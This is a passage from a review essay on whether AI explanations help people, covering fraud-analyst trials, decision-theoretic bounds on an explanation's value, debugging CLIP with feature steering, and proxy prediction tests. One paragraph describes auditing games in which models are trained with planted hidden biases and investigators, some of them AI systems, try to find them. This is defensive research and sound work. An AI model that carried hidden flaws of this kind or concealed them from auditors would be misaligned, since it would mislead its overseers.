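The risk score made analysts faster. It also made them more accurate, mainly because they blocked fewer legitimate orders. It didn't noticeably reduce lost revenue, since they caught about the same share of frauds. Adding explanations improved neither measure. TreeSHAP, a method for computing Shapley values, slowed analysts by about 16 seconds per order, and TreeInterpreter by about 14. Analysts nevertheless reported more confidence with explanations than with the score alone.

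The analysts slowed down when they were given explanations, which they wouldn't have done if they had skipped them, so inattention probably isn't the whole reason the explanations failed to help. However, they saw the conditions in a fixed order, with TreeSHAP as the first explanation and the random and irrelevant features last, so some of the delay may have come from getting used to a new display.

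The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit. With 500 orders per condition, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a change in accuracy of about 7 percentage points. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the share of frauds caught would have had to change by about 23 points to give the same chance of detection. That share dropped from 49 to about 39 percent with explanations. The drop was not statistically significant, but there were too few frauds to rule out a real decline, which would be serious.

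Because Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, they also can't tell which change made the difference. The new measure can't be the only reason, since the explanations didn't improve accuracy either. The realistic share of frauds or the option to escalate could explain the difference, or the earlier gain may have been partly luck. The two experiments led to opposite conclusions even though the same three experts did nearly the same job in both.

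A study with real experts can also overstate the value of explanations if it lacks the right comparison. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which five anesthesiologists predicted dangerous drops in patients' oxygen levels. The doctors did better with a model and its explanations than on their own. But the study didn't test them with the model's predictions alone, so the predictions may account for all of the improvement.

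### The most an explanation could add

If a well-designed trial finds that an explanation improves decisions by one percentage point, the explanation may be poor, or people's decisions may already have been so good that there was little room to improve. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes distinguishing these cases by comparing the measured improvement with the largest one possible.

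Researchers first have to specify the decision by listing the possible actions and states of the world and scoring each combination of action and state. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy. She scores 1 if she performs it and the patient has the disease, 0 if she performs it and the patient is healthy, and 0.5 if she doesn't perform it.

They then imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how the available information relates to the disease. Let *R*₀ be her average score if she must treat every patient the same way, and *R*ₓ her average score if she can use all the information about each patient. The first quantity they calculate is the theoretic value:

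theoretic value = *R*ₓ − *R*₀

If 30 percent of patients have the disease, performing a biopsy on everyone scores 0.3 and performing none scores 0.5, so *R*₀ is 0.5. If perfect use of the X-rays and records would score 0.62, the theoretic value is the difference, 0.12. Guo and colleagues estimated about the same value from real hospital data. If the value had been close to zero, no explanation could have improved much on the best fixed rule, and a trial would have been a waste of time.

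The complementary value takes into account what people already know. The ideal decision-maker now sees only what doctors decided without the explanation, and makes the best use she can of their decisions. Her average score is *R*ₕ:

complementary value = *R*ₓ − *R*ₕ

If the doctors' decisions already allow her to score 0.60, an explanation can add only 0.02 by revealing information that the doctors missed. A trial measures the behavioral value, which is the difference between people's average scores with and without the explanation. A behavioral value of 0.01 would look disappointing compared with 0.12 but quite good compared with 0.02.

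The theoretic value doesn't depend on the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction adds nothing for the ideal decision-maker, because she could already use everything in it. Chen and colleagues' alien knew too little about the subject to catch mistakes with such an explanation. Explanations of this kind are for people in between, who have relevant knowledge but don't get everything they could from the input and the prediction.

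Guo and colleagues applied their method to two earlier studies. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did badly without explanations, leaving plenty of room for improvement. Highlighting words with LIME raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own judgments lacked, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Researchers could have predicted this without running the full study by calculating this complementary value beforehand.

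In the hotel study, highlighting random words also raised accuracy, by 7 points. The confidence intervals for random and LIME highlights overlap, so the information LIME gave about the model may not account for much of the benefit. The decision-theoretic method measures how much an explanation improves decisions, but researchers still need controls such as random highlights to find out why.

Researchers also have to assign a score to every outcome, which is difficult when they don't know how much a missed diagnosis should count. Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for a range of plausible scores. A deeper objection is that people may reasonably care about things the scores leave out. In reply to *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman's blog post about the proposal, a reader imagined an AI advising a student against a physics degree because she would probably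 regret it. If the AI explains that the department mistreats women, she might enroll out of indignation. By the AI's measure, the explanation has led to a worse decision, but she may be right to want the explanation. Hullman agrees that a fuller account should cover explanations that reveal a badly specified problem.

### Finding a flaw in a model

People who build or audit models often use interpretability tools to find the models' flaws. Researchers can test the tools for this purpose by giving participants a model with a known flaw and checking whether they find it. Barez and colleagues recommend such a test, in which researchers measure how accurately and quickly people identify the cause of a model's errors with and without explanations.

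Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, watched eight machine learning researchers and engineers debug CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one task, words written across a picture caused the model to misclassify it. In the other, replacing a man with a woman made the model predict a lower-status job. Participants first saw which sparse autoencoder features had contributed most to a prediction, with a description and example images for each. They then got sliders for steering the model, which means changing a feature's activation and running the prediction again. With *a* as the original activation and *m* as the slider's position between −1 and 1, the new activation was

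*a*′ = *a*(1 + *m*)

A setting of −1 turns the feature off, and 1 doubles its activation.

Seven of the eight participants recognized the problem with the written words, and all eight recognized the gender bias and corrected the predictions in both tasks. However, no group worked without the tool, and the first phase of each task doesn't provide a baseline for the corrections because participants couldn't change predictions until they got the sliders. Both flaws were also easy to guess from the pictures, and Labarta and colleagues warn against expecting similar success with subtler flaws.

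Correcting a prediction didn't always require understanding it. One participant fixed the first problem on the fourth attempt without identifying the problem or the feature responsible. Only one of the eight participants understood how the sliders worked. The others thought, for example, that they were changing the model's weights or retraining it. Several participants pointed out that correcting one prediction doesn't show that the model will do better on other images. The participants thought aloud throughout, which may have made them more careful than they would be at work.

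Other recent studies compare tools with each other. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people looked for faults in software agents that learn by trial and error. Those who could search for particular behavior with a tool called ASQ-IT did clearly better than those who watched a summary video made by an older method. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), people looked for bias in a hate-speech detector's predictions, and some ways of highlighting words helped them more than others. These comparisons can show an engineer which tool to choose, but not whether she would have found the fault just as easily by looking at the model's mistakes.

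Adding a group without explanations needn't be expensive if the intended users are ordinary people. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people on Prolific to identify the causes of an agent's failures with or without explanations. Basic pay, at $12 an hour for a median of 21 minutes, comes to about $295. A comparable study with engineers would cost far more, which may be one reason researchers often use an AI system as the investigator.

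In auditing games, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw and measure how much a tool helps an investigator find it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes an AI investigator that examined 163 models with biases planted for medical settings. Tools for looking inside the models helped it find racial bias, but steering, one of these tools, lowered its success rate for age bias by 0.21. Guo and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether another model had been trained on toxic comments. Seeing the most important sparse autoencoder feature didn't help, and seeing the top five raised accuracy by 4 percentage points. Most of the useful information was in the top three, so the judge left much of it unused.

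The benefit of a tool in these games depends heavily on what the investigator can do without it. *Pando* (2026) used 720 models trained to follow small decision trees. When the models explained themselves accurately, questioning them worked at least as well as any tool for looking inside them. A tool may therefore look more valuable than it is if the investigator isn't allowed to ask questions. The results may also not carry over to flaws that nobody planted. Karvonen and colleagues warn that results can vary with how researchers trained the flaw into the model, and they found no benefit from three tools on more natural behavior. An AI investigator may also get more or less out of a tool than a person would, just as Hong and Roth's language models benefited from explanations that barely helped their volunteers.

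### The case for proxy tasks

Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that testing every new method on a realistic task could take enough resources to slow the field down. The fraud study needed a partner company, its production model and all three of its analysts, and it still had too few frauds to detect a moderate effect. A laboratory with twenty ways to display an explanation can't run a study like that for each one, but it can run twenty prediction tests and vary one thing at a time.

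Proxy tasks are also better than actual tasks for some scientific questions. Baer and colleagues point out that several earlier studies of incorrect explanations measured the accuracy of people working with an AI. People might do worse because the explanations confused them about the model, or because they lost trust in it and stopped using it. Better decisions are equally ambiguous, as the random highlights on hotel reviews show. A prediction test separates what people know about the model from how much they rely on it.

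When a decision study finds no benefit, a proxy task can help researchers find out why. The fraud analysts may have misunderstood the explanations, or understood them but learned nothing that helped them spot fraud. If the researchers had also asked the analysts to predict risk scores for new orders, they would know whether to improve the explanations or look for a different use for them.

Baer and colleagues also regard the ability to predict an AI's decisions as a minimal requirement for understanding it. If they are right, a method that fails a prediction test gives people little understanding, and researchers can drop it before running a more realistic study. An explanation that doesn't help participants who have nothing else to look at probably won't help busy users either.

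People can sometimes use an explanation without being able to predict the model's output. A radiologist who sees that a diagnosis depends on a label in the corner of an X-ray knows not to rely on that diagnosis, even if she can't predict the model's diagnosis for the next patient. Arora and colleagues' word lists helped people change a model's answers but not predict them. If researchers use a prediction test to eliminate methods, they should set a low passing threshold and include a second task that resembles the intended use. Otherwise, they may discard a useful method. A method that passes is worth trying on the actual task, though people may ignore its explanations there.

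### When prediction is the actual task

Some people actually need to predict what a model will do. Someone whose loan application was refused may want to know whether paying off a credit card would change the answer. Predicting this is counterfactual simulation, and she will find out whether she was right when she applies again. A manager who decides which customer questions to send to a chatbot has to predict how it will answer them, because customers will already have seen any bad answer by the time she does. Safety evaluators who have to approve a model before its release face the same problem on a larger scale, since they can test only a small part of what it might do.

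A prediction test can also directly test whether people have found a bias. In the husky experiment, which *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also describes, participants who learned to predict the model's mistakes from the background had found the model's bias.

Even in these cases, a test on typical inputs isn't enough. The driver of an automated car mainly needs to predict the rare situations where it will fail to brake and she has to take over.
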